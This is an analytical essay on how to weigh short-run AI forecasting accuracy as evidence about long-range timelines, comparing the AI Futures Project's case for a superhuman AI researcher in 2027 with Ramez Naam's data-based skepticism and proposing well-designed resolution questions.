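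Forecasts of the future can be right by accident in the same way. Suppose someone had answered the AI Digest's revenue question by multiplying the outdated $4.7 billion by 6.47. She would have forecast exactly $30.4 billion and topped the ranking, although her starting value was too low by a factor of 1.36 and her growth too high by the same factor. For 2026 she would start from the correct $30.4 billion, so a low starting value would no longer offset an overestimate of growth. If she multiplied by 6.47 again and revenue again grew by a factor of 4.75, she would forecast $197 billion and the outcome would be $144 billion. An evaluator who had checked the inputs of her successful forecast, not only those of failed ones, would have expected this error.

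## What a short-run score says about long-range dates

Whether a correct forecast of next year's AI revenue, even one made for the right reasons, should change anyone's mind about the date of human-level AI depends on what people who expect other dates forecast for the same year. If someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 forecast the same revenue, the outcome can't favour either of them.

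### The weight of an outcome

Suppose there are two rival views, a fast one and a slow one. The weight of an outcome in favour of the fast view is

weight = probability the fast view gave it / probability the slow view gave it

A reader multiplies her earlier odds on the fast view by this weight to get her new odds. The reader in this table starts by giving the fast view a 25% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 3.

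| What happened | Fast view | Slow view | Weight | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One event | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 28% |
| Five independent events like it | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.95 | 39% |
| One event | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 67% |

The five-out-of-five record in the second row only about doubles the odds favoring the fast view, because each event was also likely under the slow view. If one cause moved all five events, together they could multiply those odds by as little as 1.14.

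Misses count too. If an event has a probability of 0.8 on the fast view and 0.7 on the slow view, and it doesn't happen, that favours the slow view by a factor of 1.5 (0.3/0.2), more than a hit would have favoured the fast view. If the fast view is right, about 29 questions of the first kind supply as much evidence as one of the last kind, measuring evidence by the logarithm of these factors and averaging over hits and misses.

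Some questions distinguish well between forecasters only if they resolve one way. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

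### From an indicator to a date

Benchmark results bear on a distant date only through an assumption about how the two are connected. Suppose people who expect human-level AI early are 90% sure that benchmark scores will rise quickly, and people who expect it late are 60% sure. If the results favour "quickly" over "slowly" by a factor *L*, their weight in favour of an early date is

(0.9 × *L* + 0.1) / (0.6 × *L* + 0.4)

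If *L* is 17, the weight is 1.45. However large *L* becomes, the weight can't exceed 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

A value of 17 is realistic. On the tournament's questions about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the product of the probabilities that experts gave to what happened was about 17 times the superforecasters' product, assuming independent outcomes. On each question alone, the ratio was between 2.2 and 3.5. This is fairly good evidence that the experts understood benchmark progress better, but it would hardly help in choosing between early and late dates if the connection were as weak as in the example.

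Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between him and Lifland is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. The two could agree on every benchmark score for next year and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

### Do accurate forecasters hold different long-run views?

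In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. If the best short-run forecasters had mostly expected one kind of future, that would have been a reason to give their long-range estimates more weight.

If all 169 participants were in that comparison, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The result therefore makes a strong link between measured accuracy and long-run views unlikely. But a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. If lasting skill explained only a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and long-run views would appear as 0.15.

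The questions also mixed AI with climate, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, so someone with unusual insight into AI could still have had an average score. The tournament compared accuracy with views about risk rather than dates, and someone who expects AGI soon may still think it will be safe.

The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are more credible. Accurate and inaccurate participants held similar long-term views, so listening only to the accurate ones would have made little difference. Nobody can yet test whether short-run skill carries over to distant events.

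The null result from the AI Digest survey is even weaker evidence. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did tend to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, so the two groups' accuracy could in principle have differed. But there were only five benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that performance on them is quite correlated. Higher forecasts would generally have been more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld, where the median forecast was too low, and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high.

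Even when the groups disagree about a benchmark, the result may give us little evidence for either side. Suppose one group had forecast 45% on FrontierMath and the other 35%, each with a standard deviation of 15 points. The actual score of 40.7% would favour the higher forecast by a factor of only 1.03, because it fell almost midway between them.

The survey also had few respondents with long timelines. Half of all respondents expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. The similar scores are therefore almost no evidence about the judgement of someone who expects it in 2070.

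Short-run success doesn't even guarantee success the following year. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she writes that her new forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative" a month after she made them.

### The case for 2027

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project and the writer Ramez Naam used different data from inside AI companies to reach very different conclusions about how close AI is to taking over research.

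The AI Futures Project relied most on METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR attributed about 80% of a rough doubling in pace to AI. On a log scale, that is a speedup of 2^0.8, or 1.74, close to the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a speedup this large is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then use several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

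| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
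| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, given a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

"Research taste" means skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. The first method is the group's most persuasive argument, because it assumes that automation won't accelerate progress further. By the group's figures, the recent pace is enough to reach the milestone by the end of 2027. But the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on about a year of data from one company.

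METR's measurement is also uncertain. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But METR may have underestimated the speedup if automating more research tasks accelerates progress further.

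METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depends heavily on the choice of data and method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Outsiders can't determine which estimate is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR, said the debate most needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

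People changed their forecasts by different amounts after the same report because they had expected different things. The AI Futures Project, whose model had given this speedup less than a 4% chance, changed its forecasts a great deal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi describes making only minor updates because he already thought progress was accelerating. He also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3, which is the top of Greenblatt's range.

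The group's February 2027 date is the least convincing. It comes from keeping only the runs of its model that match a 1.7-fold speedup, which treats an uncertain estimate as known. Suppose the model's median for the speedup had been 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration implies roughly 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's contribution. If that is an 80% range, combining it with the model's forecast on a log scale gives a speedup of about 1.4. The group could fairly reply that a model whose forecast fits the evidence this poorly deserves less weight than the calculation gives it.

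### Naam's case from real work

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, wants forecasters to stop being "AI theorists" and start from the data that companies now publish about how they use AI. From those data, he finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time at research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's own figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

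He compares these lengths with METR-style time horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index, using a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling. The estimated horizons are six to nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*'s original path is more than 100 times too high on the same comparison.

Naam accepts that the charts may correctly describe benchmark performance, but objects that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, and so leave out the messiness of real work. He also thinks that Anthropic accelerated largely because it was catching up with the leading companies. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they don't establish how much AI contributed.

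The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, by contrast, was "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The two findings may be compatible, since companies also spend money on staff and experiments.

Part of Naam's gap may come from how people define task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and by some estimates a specialist who knows the work could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's lengths reflect specialists' times, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about 3.3-fold. Naam knows about this difference but points out that the gaps are larger than tenfold.

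If the gap stays constant at a factor of 33, someone who mistakes benchmark lengths for real ones will be only about 20 months too early. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and this estimate assumes that lengths double every four months. The forecasts would be wrong by many years only if the gap kept growing, as Naam says it does.

His evidence that it is growing covers June to October 2026, and a four-month doubling time predicts only one doubling in that period. If the June and October figures each have an independent error of half a doubling, even measuring no growth would favour a forecast of "no growth" over "one doubling" by a factor of only 2.7. Researchers also choose which tasks they give to AI. If they hand over harder tasks as the models improve, the measured length can stay flat.

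### Where the two sides predict different measurements

Both sides can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, so another record on a coding test would do little to settle the dispute. Naam's criticism of METR's chart also weakens the group's November forecast less than it weakens the original *AI 2027* graph. Lifland and colleagues had already written in August that basing forecasts on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", and most of their November methods extend other measurements.

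The clearest disagreement is about how fast the length of real research tasks that AI can handle reliably will grow. For a company to prefer AI to its entire human research staff by the end of 2027, AI will have to handle tasks much longer than 16 minutes reliably. Naam's data suggest that this length is growing far more slowly than the forecasts require.

They also differ on whether Anthropic's acceleration will last. If AI caused most of it, progress should stay fast or speed up further as the models improve. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, its progress should slow towards the industry's usual pace once it has caught up. The best score from any company is a better indicator here than Anthropic's own score, because a company that is still catching up can't raise it. But the best score needs to include unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone who looks only at public models can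 argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress.

Epoch AI quotes a general version of this distinction from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models become more *impressive* at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more *useful* at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks its survey results largely support him, except possibly on revenue, which grew faster than either group expected. Questions about usefulness should therefore distinguish the two views better than questions about benchmark scores.

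### Writing a question that separates the views

Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher has to complete, with 80% success, tasks that take people a 40-hour week. Going from OpenAI's 16 minutes in October 2026 to 40 hours in December 2027 takes 7.2 doublings in 14 months, or about one every two months. Someone who expects slow progress might predict one every seven months.

| | Doubling time | Expected length in March 2027 | Chance of more than 50 minutes |
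|---|---|---|---|
| Fast view | 1.9 months | 96 minutes | 83% |
| Slow view | 7 months | 26 minutes | 18% |

The last column assumes that each view's forecast has a standard deviation of one doubling. A result above 50 minutes would favour the fast view by a factor of 4.7, and one below 50 would favour the slow view by the same factor. The reader who began at 25% would move up to 61% or down to 7%. A threshold of 20 minutes would be much less useful, because AI would probably pass it under either view.

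The AI Futures Project hasn't endorsed these numbers, and might say that growth will come late, as AI takes over more of the research. Both sides should give their own probabilities before anyone sets the threshold. If those probabilities are similar, the question isn't worth asking, however important the indicator seems.

The wording also has to specify how to measure the result. OpenAI changed its method when it updated its data in November, so a question about its next release should state the version, what happens if the method changes again, and whether to use OpenAI's raw figure or apply Naam's adjustments. An outside group could draw a fixed sample of real tasks now and test later models on it, so that a change in the mix of tasks doesn't decide the result.

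Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* distinguishes software tasks that are easy and cheap to check from the rest, and reports that AI has completed some very large ones of the first kind. An evaluator could also compare AI's performance on two sets of software tasks that take people equally long, one easy to check and one hard. Both sides would expect AI to do well on the first set. If Naam is right about messy work, AI should do much worse on the second, and the difference should persist through 2027.

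One of the triggers that Sarma and colleagues propose for rethinking longer timelines also concerns real work. It is met when AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. But people could reasonably disagree about what "substantially" means, or about whether to measure the share of research by hours, tasks or money.

Stating a threshold in advance doesn't prevent such disputes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A question like this needs a named judge from outside the company who has access to the relevant data.

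Once the wording is fixed, both sides should publish it on a dated page that neither can edit, along with their probabilities and how a deliberate pause would affect the question. They should do this before the next data release, because a forecast written afterwards can't be tested against that data. In November, for instance, Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress within weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

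Each side should also say how far a given result would move its date. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. A Redwood Research writer who thinks this is about 6% likely gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but wishes it had made intermediate predictions too. If the AI Futures Project expects nothing distinctive to happen before late 2027, it should say so when it registers its forecast. Naam could then not cite an uneventful spring as evidence against the forecast, nor could the group cite an eventful one as evidence for it.
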